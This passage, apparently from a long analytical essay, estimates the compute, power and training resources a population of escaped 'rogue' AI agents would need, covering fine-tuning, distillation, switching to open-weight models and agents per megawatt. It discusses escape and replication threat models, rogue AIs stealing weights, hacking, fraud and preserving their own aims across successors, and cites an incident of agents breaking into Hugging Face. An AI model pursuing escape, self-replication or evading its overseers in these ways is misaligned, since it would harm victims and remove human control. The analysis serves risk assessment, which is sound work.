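Greenblatt thought this period of scarcity might be short, possibly three months or less. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and perhaps as capable overall, though it was trained only about 18 months later. That is roughly a 20-fold improvement per year. Greenblatt chose the example because it was striking, but expected AI-assisted research to speed up such gains. With a 50-fold improvement per year, the 20,000 experts would become a million in one year. By then the company could also run a smaller number of AIs well beyond human ability. A rogue AI would benefit from these savings only if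 it could get the newer models or develop similar improvements itself.

Greenblatt also noted that running AIs at the level of top experts might not be the best use of the hardware. An operator might achieve more by using less computation on each task and completing more tasks. A rogue population could do the same, performing the work of many ordinary programmers or fraudsters instead of a few dozen leading scientists.

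### A population that cannot train

A finished model does not get better just by running. An AI that escapes with its weights but has no means to train keeps roughly the abilities it had when it escaped, while its rivals keep training better models.

One critic of the replication scenario gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Someone with sole access to it in 2011 could probably have become a millionaire, because nothing else at the time was nearly as capable. A business built on it in 2026 would quickly lose its customers to firms using current models. A rogue AI that had to support itself would likewise lose business to newer models, and would find it harder each year to pay for its servers.

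Crime would also become harder, because companies can repeatedly use a frontier model to attack their own software and repair the weaknesses it finds. A weaker model is then unlikely to find a way in. On this view, an escaped AI is most dangerous in its first months. To remain dangerous for years, a rogue population would have to train successors at the pace of the leading labs, which would require a training cluster with spare capacity for experiments.

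People who think rogue replication is a serious risk reply that a rogue AI might steal a newer model or download an open-weight one instead of training its own. They also argue that rogue AIs that kept improving could catch up with the labs if companies and governments slowed development because AI had begun to look dangerous. One participant in the 2024 debate guessed that powerful rogue AIs would make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. Critics replied that governments able to enforce a slowdown could also cut rogue AIs off from most of the chips they needed.

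### Whether a rogue population needs to match its opponents

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky compares AI with humanity. He asks what a huge population of skilled workers could do to human civilisation using only the internet, and does not require them to outnumber other AIs. Critics can reply that AIs working for people should count on humanity's side. That is fair only if those AIs are reliable, and several critics of the replication scenario worry more about misaligned AIs inside companies than about escaped ones.

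Some kinds of harm don't require parity on either count. An AI that only has to break into computers, copy itself and hide can be dangerous without being the best at anything else. It may also run on stolen hardware, while its victims pay for their defence. A security specialist in the debate estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a targeted attack by a moderately skilled group for more than a few weeks. The specialist mostly sees companies that have just been attacked, so even this adjusted estimate may be too pessimistic. But it suggests that better defensive models won't help much if organisations are slow to fix known weaknesses.

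Even estimates from people who expected hardware to limit the threat allow for hundreds of thousands of rogue agents or more. One critic forecast that rogue agents would never control more than 1% of the world's inference computing at any one time. If inference used half of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, 1% would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run almost 290,000 copies in the earlier example. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2027 rogue replication timeline*, a scenario about escaped AIs, thought that models of roughly human level would be too large for a rogue population to exceed a few million.

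The labs also use most of their computing power for other work. OpenAI split its capacity in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its users. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a company that moved chips to defence would reduce its research or revenue. Dean assumed that a leading company used about 2% of its computing power to monitor AI systems in 2025, rising to 4% by the end of 2027. Two per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 35,000 H100-equivalents, three and a half times a rogue fleet of 10,000 and about a third of one with 100,000. The company would use most of that capacity to monitor its own models and customers.

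In an emergency, however, companies could move chips to defence. Two per cent of the five developers' combined capacity would exceed that of a rogue fleet of 100,000. Owners can also switch off and reset a data centre that an AI has taken over, without needing more or better AI than the attacker. Defenders do have the advantage shown in the table, but how much of it they could use depends on how soon they noticed an attack and whether they could find the machines the AI was running on. People who argue that the replication risk is serious doubt that the labs are ready, and point to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

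### Where the two views part

How large a rogue population must be to cause a disaster depends partly on its aims and on how people respond, which figures about hardware cannot settle. Much of the remaining disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- Does a rogue AI have to train its own models, or can it keep obtaining recent weights?
- How many agents can a megawatt run on real workloads with long contexts?
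- How much computation does useful work take? Depending on the answer, 10,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of a few dozen people or of more than ten thousand.
- Which parts of the work need fast links between chips? Agents that can run on scattered servers are harder to find than a single large cluster.
- Who has the necessary electricity and chips? A site of 17 megawatts is within reach of many more countries than one of 400 megawatts or several gigawatts, but only if they can also get the accelerators.

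## How much power a frontier training run takes, and whether a rogue AI would need one

A frontier training run sets the scale of facility that a rogue AI would need if it had to build its own models. The number of chips in a run follows from four quantities:

chips = C / (s × u × T)

C is the computation in FLOP, s is the rated speed of one chip in FLOP per second, u is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice (its utilisation), and T is the length of the run in seconds. The power of the run is the number of chips multiplied by the facility power each one needs. A developer can reduce this power by buying more efficient chips, raising their utilisation or training for longer.

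*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the American electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, reports that training runs usually achieve 30 to 40% utilisation. Many recent frontier runs lasted close to 100 days, and the longest that any developer has disclosed for a recent large model took 180 days. There is little point in training for more than about 15 months, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a rival could start later, finish on the same day and have a better model.

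### Grok 4 as a worked example

Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest publicly known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the run would take about 350 million H100-hours.

Epoch AI separately estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. That would require 56% utilisation, or some use of faster 8-bit arithmetic. The estimate relies on what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and on an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up, so an error of this size is unsurprising.

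xAI trained the model at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to EPRI, at least 100,000 H100s took part, and the site had a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that size, 246 million H100-hours take a little over 100 days. The estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity would then average 126 megawatts over the run. Epoch AI's cost estimate of $490 million works out at $2 per H100-hour.

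xAI later doubled Colossus to 200,000 GPUs and about 300 megawatts, and it is unclear how many were running while it trained Grok 4. With all 200,000, the run would have taken about 51 days at twice the power, for the same amount of energy.

### How fast the power of a run is growing

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster drawing 22 megawatts, so the power of the largest known run rose about sevenfold in roughly two years. EPRI found growth of 2.2 times a year from 2018 to 2025.

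The white paper explains this rate by dividing the growth in computation by the growth in chip efficiency and run length. If each year computation grows fourfold, chips become 40% more efficient, and runs become 26% longer, then power grows by a factor of 4 / (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3. This is close to the measured rate, although the three inputs come from different sets of models.

EPRI expects power to grow somewhat faster, by 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, because developers have less room to lengthen their runs. The largest run would grow from about 100 megawatts in early 2025 to 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4–16 gigawatts by 2030. The forecast does not model whether utilities could supply that much. It also assumes that developers would build larger clusters to compensate for the limit on run length, though they might instead accept slower growth in computation.

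By late 2026, public data lagged behind this trend. According to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, the largest run in Epoch AI's database as of August 2026 still averaged just over 100 megawatts. Developers have probably trained larger models since Grok 4 without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate the power used with confidence.

In the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, one outsider suggested 10²⁷ FLOP as a reasonable rough estimate for training Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model. They calculated that 300 megawatts could supply 200,000 H100s, which would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision. That power figure is close to EPRI's forecast, in which one year of growth would have taken the largest run from 100 megawatts to between 220 and 290.

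*Model size scaling in 2023 2031* uses the same figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and projects a model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. If chips become 40% more efficient each year and the run again lasts three months, training that model would take about 2.3 gigawatts, slightly above EPRI's range for 2028.

### The campus is larger than the run

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks data centres by IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware alone. In early November 2026, the largest was the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts, just over a gigawatt. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824.

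A month later, 钛媒体's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍* reported that Colossus 2 had taken the lead with 1,246 megawatts. Elon Musk said its capacity would double in about 30 days, which would bring it to roughly 2.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI had projected 1.5 gigawatts for early 2027. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts by 2028.

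To estimate the power a whole facility needs, Epoch AI normally multiplies its IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others. New Carlisle would then need about 1.2 gigawatts and Colossus 2 about 1.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI infers many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about four in five to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

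Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, close to the growth rate for the power of training runs. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. The gap between the two rates implies that each megawatt supports about 43% more computation every year, in line with the 40% improvement in chip efficiency.

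The size of these sites is a poor guide to the size of a training run. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated in August that the site had computing capacity equal to 1.1 million H100s. If all of that capacity went to one job and was used as efficiently as the chips that trained Grok 4, it could repeat that run in about nine days. But SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor share the site. It also grew in stages. The first cluster, of about 110,000 GB200 processors drawing 210 megawatts, came online in October 2025, eight months after land clearing began.

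EPRI notes that companies may build more capacity than any one run needs, to keep open the option of a very large run. If they don't need that run, they can use the chips for smaller models or for inference. A developer can also spread one run over several sites.

The largest run for which there is reasonable evidence therefore used 150 to 300 megawatts. A rogue AI would have needed a site with roughly that much power to match the frontier models of 2025 or early 2026. It would need a gigawatt or more to match those of 2028, according to EPRI's forecast.

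### The work before the final run

Developers need power for experiments as well as for the final training run. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that AI's power use was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. A developer following that pattern would need about as much power for experiments as for training.

Developers run experiments to learn which methods are worth using in a large training run. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has said they need to do this before committing to a long and costly run, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports. The article cites Grok 4 as a possible warning. xAI used more data in the model's first stage of training than any other developer had at the time, yet evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect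 that xAI lacked improvements its rivals had found through experiments.

A rogue AI would face the same problem with fewer chips. It could read published research, and it might steal a developer's unpublished methods along with the weights. Otherwise it would have to find those improvements itself, on hardware it also needed to run its agents.

### Training from scratch on a small site

A ten-megawatt facility with 5,900 H100s would take 4.8 years to supply the 246 million H100-hours used to train Grok 4. Finishing within 15 months would take about 22,500 H100s and 38 megawatts. With Nvidia's B200s, which do 62% more computation per watt, the run would need about 24 megawatts.

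Better methods would also help. EPRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer using the best methods available seventeen months after Grok 4's release might match it with about a fifth of the computation. The ten-megawatt site could then train the model in a year, but the result would match a model xAI had released two and a half years earlier.

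The ten-megawatt site could easily handle smaller training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training computation, and EPRI estimates that training it required about 3 megawatts. The planned South Korean run on 512 B200s would need about 1.2 megawatts of facility power. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 2.1 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which the ten-megawatt site could supply in two weeks.

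METR's reference fleet of 10,000 H100s, drawing 17 megawatts, could perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is more than the estimates of GPT-4's training compute and about 7% of Grok 4's. A modest facility could therefore train a capable model from scratch, though not one that would compete with that year's best models.

A population of rogue agents would rarely have reason to train a model from scratch. It already has a model, and Moonshot AI gives away one better than any a small site could train. The agents would get more from the same hardware by improving an existing model.

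### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples of the desired behaviour. A rogue population could use records of its own successes, such as a break-in or a job that a customer paid for.

Fine-tuning an existing model can take very little computation. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and about 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity, less than an average American home uses in half a day. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on competition mathematics.

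The worked examples came from one of Google's models, so *s1* was also a case of distillation. The experiment shows that an operator can bring out an ability with little training, but the base model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and a thousand examples would not teach it a field it had never seen.

For very large models, memory matters more than the amount of arithmetic. Training commonly uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weight, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. Training Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights this way would take 45 terabytes, the combined memory of 560 H100s, which would need nearly a megawatt. Running the model takes 32 H100s. An operator can avoid most of the extra memory with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

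Distillation also works well for making small agents. The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving a model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation from a larger model took 1,800 and gave better results on reasoning tests. One server with eight GPUs could do the distillation in nine or ten days, using about 3 megawatt-hours of electricity.

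A small model could take over routine work and leave the large one for harder tasks. But to improve its best agents, the population would need a teacher model stronger than the one it already runs. The obvious candidates are the closed frontier models, which anyone can query for a fee.

Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $20 per million tokens of output, twice the price that *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives for Kimi K3.1 Pro. At the Claude price, a training set of 800,000 answers averaging 5,000 tokens each would cost about $80,000. Developers try to detect and block customers who buy output to train a model.

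How much they can prevent is in dispute. 佘 (2026) recounts in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that American companies and security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation in the autumn of 2026, and that Anthropic strengthened its defences. Chinese developers then went two months without a major release, which some people took as proof that Chinese progress depended on copying. Kimi K3.1 Pro later came close to the frontier despite the new defences, and 佘 treats this as the plainest counterexample to the accusation. It is fair evidence that distillation is not the only route, but outsiders cannot tell how much distilled data a developer has used or when it was collected.

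### Reinforcement learning

Developers have put a growing share of their computing into reinforcement learning. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025) reports that xAI used as much computing for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If so, the reinforcement learning took about 123 million H100-hours.

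Generating the model's attempts at tasks is ordinary inference. Generating a token takes two FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if the model trains on every token it generates. At the utilisation rates in the earlier example, 15% for generation and 40% for training, generation takes nearly half of the chips' time. If the developer discards half of the attempts because they teach the model nothing, generation takes almost two thirds of the time.

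A rogue population would already have servers set up for inference, and its agents would be attempting real tasks all day. It could learn from those attempts if it could tell which had succeeded. Success is easy to judge when a program either runs or fails, and harder to judge for work such as persuading people or planning months ahead.

DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model (2025) gives the computation for a complete programme of this kind. Starting from the finished DeepSeek-V3 base, the company used 512 H800 GPUs (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market) for about 280 hours. With data preparation included, the total was 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what it had used to train the base model. This total excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments. The GPUs would need about 0.9 megawatts of facility power and use 250 megawatt-hours.

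The American start-up Prime Intellect did something closer to what a rogue AI would have to do when it improved a base model that it had not trained itself. Its *INTELLECT-3* report (2025) describes about two months of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a Chinese open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, using 512 H200 GPUs. That is about 740,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of less than one megawatt.

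The table converts these jobs into the time each would take on a small site, counting every GPU-hour as one H100-hour.

| Training job | H100-hours | On a 1 MW site | On a 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 | 1,800 | 3 hours | 20 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | 10 days | 1 day |
| INTELLECT-3, starting from an existing base | 740,000 | 7 weeks | 5 days |
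| Training Kimi K2 from scratch | 2.1 million | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning for Grok 4 | 123 million | 24 years | 2.4 years |
| Grok 4 in full | 246 million | 48 years | 4.8 years |

The two reinforcement learning programmes differ by a factor of more than 800, and it is unclear where in that range a rogue population's needs would fall. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-R1, so running R1's programme on it would take about a month at the one-megawatt site. Modern agents also work through much longer tasks than R1 did, so each attempt takes more computation.

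Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much this stage alone can improve a model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released three months earlier. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company kept the same base and applied substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. At its October launch, the model scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 58 for the best closed model. Moonshot AI achieved this improvement without a new pretraining run, but it had a developer's staff, data and computing power. It did not say in its launch announcement how much computation it used.

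### Switching to newer open-weight models

The least demanding way for a rogue population to keep up is to replace its model whenever a better one appears, which would require no training. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about the same size as Kimi K3, so it should run on the same servers. At four bits per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which an operator could download in a little over three hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

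How well this works depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

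Other open-weight models were between 71 and 130 days behind at release, including Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. If a population of agents switched to each new model, its lag would shrink at each release and then grow by a day each day until the next. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, so an operator still using it just before K3.1 Pro's weights came out would have been more than six months behind.

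Epoch AI finds that the training computation of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. Methods also improve threefold a year, so effective computation grows fifteenfold, doubling about every three months. A population that switched models and stayed three months behind would therefore have models with roughly half the effective training computation of its rivals' models, while one that kept its original model would fall behind by a factor of 15 in a year. The argument that an escaped AI would soon be out of date is strong if the population keeps its original model, but much weaker if it switches.

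Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The average difference in score was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A discussion of *How far behind are open models* put DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, five months behind one group of closed models and eight or nine behind another, depending on the score threshold used.

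All these measurements also leave out models that leading developers have not released. As Raschka points out, a lab may have reached a given score earlier with a private model. Defenders with access to such models would have a larger lead than the public figures suggest.

The lag could widen if closed developers found a way to improve their models that others could not copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests they may do so through reinforcement learning on feedback from their own users. A rogue population would have no comparable feedback unless it ran a popular service.

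Developers can also hold back particular skills. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), as Maier describes. A rogue AI that switched to this model would gain general ability but might become worse at breaking into computers. It could try to restore the skill by fine-tuning, or keep both models and use the older one for attacks.

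A model behind the frontier is already enough for some attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Such attacks rely on the delay between publishing a fix and releasing the update that contains it, and giving defenders better models does not by itself remove that delay.

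Switching models creates another difficulty if the AI has aims of its own, because the new model may not share them. A population that handed its servers to Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep its money, stolen passwords and written plans, but the new agents might refuse to continue. The old model would have to fine-tune the new one to adopt its aims and check that this had worked, which human developers cannot yet do reliably. An AI that cared about its goals might prefer to improve its own weights, even if that took more computing power. A person using AI agents for crime would have less reason to hesitate about switching.

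### What would settle the question

Whether a rogue AI needs a frontier training campus now depends mostly on how much it can gain from other people's models and from further training that takes little computation. A developer could show how much computation such training needs by publishing the amount used to further train a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ten-megawatt site could repeat a million H100-hours of training in a week, but a hundred million would take it almost two years, and the AI population would then depend on new releases from other developers.

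The second part needs measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models in the skills that matter to a rogue AI, such as hacking, fraud and earning money online. General indexes mostly test mathematics, coding and knowledge. Tests that developers have not seen would be more reliable, because a model can score well on a public benchmark without being equally good at similar work.

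Researchers could also test the ageing argument by having agents attack isolated computer systems that defenders had hardened with the newest model. The agents would run models three, six or twelve months old, and the researchers would record how often they broke in. If the success rate fell sharply after three months, even a population that always used the latest open-weight model would struggle, and it would need a near-frontier training programme to stay dangerous. If year-old models still succeeded often, a small site without a training cluster could remain a threat for at least a year.

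A rogue AI could come to need its own training run if developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models. Populations already running would keep the models they had, but those models would become outdated at the faster rate, and improving them would take as much computing power as in the first of these measurements.

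## How many agents one megawatt can run

A rogue population that relies on other people's models needs electricity mainly to run its agents. The ratio between training and inference gives a theoretical number of copies, but it treats every chip as fully busy and leaves out most of what an agent reads. A more realistic estimate starts from the number of tokens that a rack of accelerators can write each second:

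agents per megawatt = racks per megawatt × tokens per second per rack / tokens per second per agent

Epoch AI's model of inference, published in May 2026, gives the most detailed public estimate of a rack's output. It assumes that each user expects at least 35 tokens a second, which is a reasonable speed for one busy agent. An agent working nonstop at that speed would write about three million tokens a day. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees used about one million output tokens a day each. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

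### Arithmetic and memory in one rack

Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, running on a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. Each agent in a batch sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. For both prefill and decode, Epoch AI calculated how long the chips take to do the arithmetic and how long they take to move data to and from memory.

For the arithmetic, it divided the number of operations by the rack's rated speed. For the memory time, it divided the size of the weights and the KV cache by the rack's memory speed of 576 terabytes per second. The results, in milliseconds for the whole batch, are:

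| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill (8,000 tokens) | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode (1,000 tokens) | 0.3 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

In prefill, the chips read the weights only once for the whole input, so arithmetic takes nearly all the time. In decode, they read the weights again for each of the 1,000 output tokens. Those reads account for the fixed 868 milliseconds, and memory speed limits decode.

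Kimi K2.6 stores its KV cache in compressed form to reduce this burden. Compression roughly quadruples the arithmetic for relating a new token to earlier ones but greatly reduces the data the chips have to read.

Prefill leaves the memory mostly idle and decode leaves the arithmetic circuits mostly idle, so operators run them together. In this technique, called chunked prefill, the chips process the next batch's input while they write output for the current one. With perfect overlap, a full cycle takes 1.3 × B milliseconds of arithmetic or 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of data movement, whichever is longer.

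Data movement takes longer than arithmetic in batches smaller than about 1,090, using the rounded figures in the table, or about 870 in Epoch AI's full calculation. In larger batches, arithmetic takes longer.

A rack's total output stops rising at about 870 agents, but the rack can serve far more than that. With 870 agents, each would in theory receive more than 700 tokens a second, about 20 times the 35 it needs. An operator can keep adding agents, which share the same total output, until each receives only 35 tokens a second.

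Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check, raises output only while memory is the limit. Epoch AI estimates that it triples decode output at a fixed batch size. Total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because prefill takes as long as before. The rack also reaches its maximum output with a smaller batch, which helps operators with fewer agents.

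With these methods, Epoch AI put the rack's theoretical output at a little over 600,000 tokens a second.

### Correcting the theory with benchmark runs

Real servers also lose time to communication between chips, uneven loads and imperfect software. To allow for this, Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of the similar Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia GPUs. The runs came from InferenceX, a public collection of inference tests by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

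The model fitted best when the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds at every decode step. With these settings, its estimate for the rack fell to 400,000 tokens a second, enough for about 11,400 agents at 35 tokens a second each.

The rack draws up to 120 kilowatts, or about 190 with cooling and other facility overhead. Each agent therefore needs about 10 watts at the rack, or about 17 with overhead, so one megawatt of facility power could run about 60,000 agents.

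The 400,000-token figure is an extrapolation. Before the correction, Epoch AI's model overestimated the test runs' output by an average factor of five. The error was smaller in the runs with the highest output, but the largest of these used far fewer chips than a full rack contains. If the theoretical output of a full rack were also five times too high, the rack would serve about 3,700 agents at 52 watts each.

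### How context length changes the answer

Few agents work with inputs as short as 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI cites evidence that requests from coding agents average about 25,000 tokens, and notes that some sessions reach several hundred thousand. The arithmetic grows faster than the length of the input, because the model has to relate each token to all the earlier ones.

Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 chips and their successors, the GB300s, could produce a total of 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000. Output therefore falls by a factor of 40 when inputs are 16 times as long. These 3.4 million chips would fill about 47,000 racks, so each rack would produce about 420,000 tokens a second with the shorter inputs and 10,600 with the longer ones.

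A rack producing 10,600 tokens a second can serve only about 300 agents at 35 tokens a second each. Each agent would need about 400 watts at the rack and 630 watts of facility power, almost 40 times as much as with short inputs.

A similar estimate for inputs of 25,000 tokens starts from Epoch AI's maximum useful batch of 130. Such a batch takes just over a second, which gives about 120,000 tokens a second in theory and 76,000 after the same correction. A rack would then run about 2,200 agents at roughly 90 watts each.

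### Reusing what an agent has already read

These estimates assume that the chips reprocess an agent's whole input with every request. In practice, operators can keep the KV cache between turns and process only the new input.

SemiAnalysis built a benchmark around this pattern. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a collection of coding sessions with many turns, bursts of work by sub-agents and contexts of up to a million tokens. More than 95% of the input is already in the cache. At that rate, an agent with 128,000 tokens in context would need prefill for at most 6,400 of them.

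The same pattern appears in commercial traffic. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read.

Reuse saves arithmetic, but the chips still have to read each agent's whole cache from memory for every token they write. Memory then limits the number of agents:

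agents per rack = ((1/v − d) × W − M) / K

Here v is each agent's speed in tokens per second, d is the fixed delay per step, W is the memory speed the rack achieves, M is the size of the weights, and K is the size of one agent's cache.

At 35 tokens a second, the rack has 28.6 milliseconds for each step, and the fixed delay uses 5 of them. The rack can read about 4.1 terabytes in the remaining 23.6 milliseconds if it runs at 30% of its rated memory speed. The weights take up 0.5 terabytes of that, which leaves about 3.6 terabytes for the agents' caches. With 128,000 tokens in context, each cache is about 4.5 gigabytes, so the rack can serve about 800 agents.

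| Tokens in context | Agents per rack, no reuse | Power per agent | Agents per rack, full reuse | Power per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 11,400 | 17 W | 12,800 | 15 W |
| 25,000 | 2,200 | 90 W | 4,100 | 47 W |
| 128,000 | 300 | 630 W | 800 | 240 W |

Reuse makes little difference with short contexts but cuts the power per agent by more than half with long ones. The last two columns assume that the chips can process new input with otherwise idle arithmetic capacity, which is roughly right if over 95% of the input is in the cache. They also leave out speculative decoding, which would lower the power further because the chips would read the cache once for several tokens.

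An operator also has to decide what to do with the caches of agents that are waiting for a tool to finish. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* distinguishes between keeping them in the accelerator's own memory, keeping them in the server's ordinary memory, and recomputing them from the text. The GPUs in a GB200 rack together have nearly 14 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights and almost 3,000 caches of 4.5 gigabytes. If agents pause often, there could therefore be more of them than the 800 that can write at the same time.

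### Agents per megawatt on working systems

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that directly measures how many agents a system can run. It replays recorded sessions of up to 200 turns in which agents fixed problems in public code repositories. The testers add agents until the system can no longer meet a set speed and response time. Operators may reuse cached input and use speculative decoding, as they would in a commercial service.

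Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* gives an average input of about 27,000 tokens and a median pause of one second while a tool runs. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* gives a median output of about 150 tokens.

Nvidia published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, at a target of 30 tokens a second. A GB300 rack ran 57.5 agents per GPU, or 61,400 per megawatt. The older H200 ran 1.4 agents per GPU, or 2,600 per megawatt.

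These megawatts cover only the GPUs and their memory. Multiplying by 2.44, the ratio of facility power to the GPUs' rated draw, gives about 40 watts per agent on the GB300 and 940 watts on the H200. One megawatt of facility power would then run about 25,000 agents on the GB300 and 1,100 on the older H200. The conversion is approximate because the ratio uses rated draw, while Artificial Analysis measured actual draw, which can be well below the rating.

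The GB300 result is close to the 47 watts calculated for cached contexts of 25,000 tokens. The chip and the model differ, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the calculation gives the right order of magnitude.

An agent in this benchmark also averages fewer than 30 tokens a second. The target speed applies only after the first token arrives, which may take up to 10 seconds. At 30 tokens a second, 150 tokens take five seconds. If the agent also waits two seconds for the first token and one second for a tool, it averages about 19 tokens a second.

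The difference between the two chips is worth treating with caution because Nvidia supplied the tuned settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis worked out the H200 settings itself and says they may leave more room for improvement. Callahan also notes in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* that Artificial Analysis developed the benchmark with Nvidia.

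Even so, the difference is far too large for arithmetic speed alone to explain. A B200 does only about 62% more computation per watt than an H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H200. Much of the rest comes from lower-precision arithmetic, faster memory and the fast links that let 72 GPUs work together.

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that inference performance can improve much more than arithmetic speed suggests. Li uses the index to estimate how fast the world's capacity to run agents is growing.

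For a rogue AI, the type of chip could matter as much as the number. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, seven H100s could run a thousand copies of Kimi K3, but at the rate measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a thousand agents would need about 710 H200s. METR's reference fleet of 10,000 H100-equivalents would run about 14,000 agents if it consisted of H200s, compared with 36,000 in the earlier example based on a training cluster.

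### What one server can do

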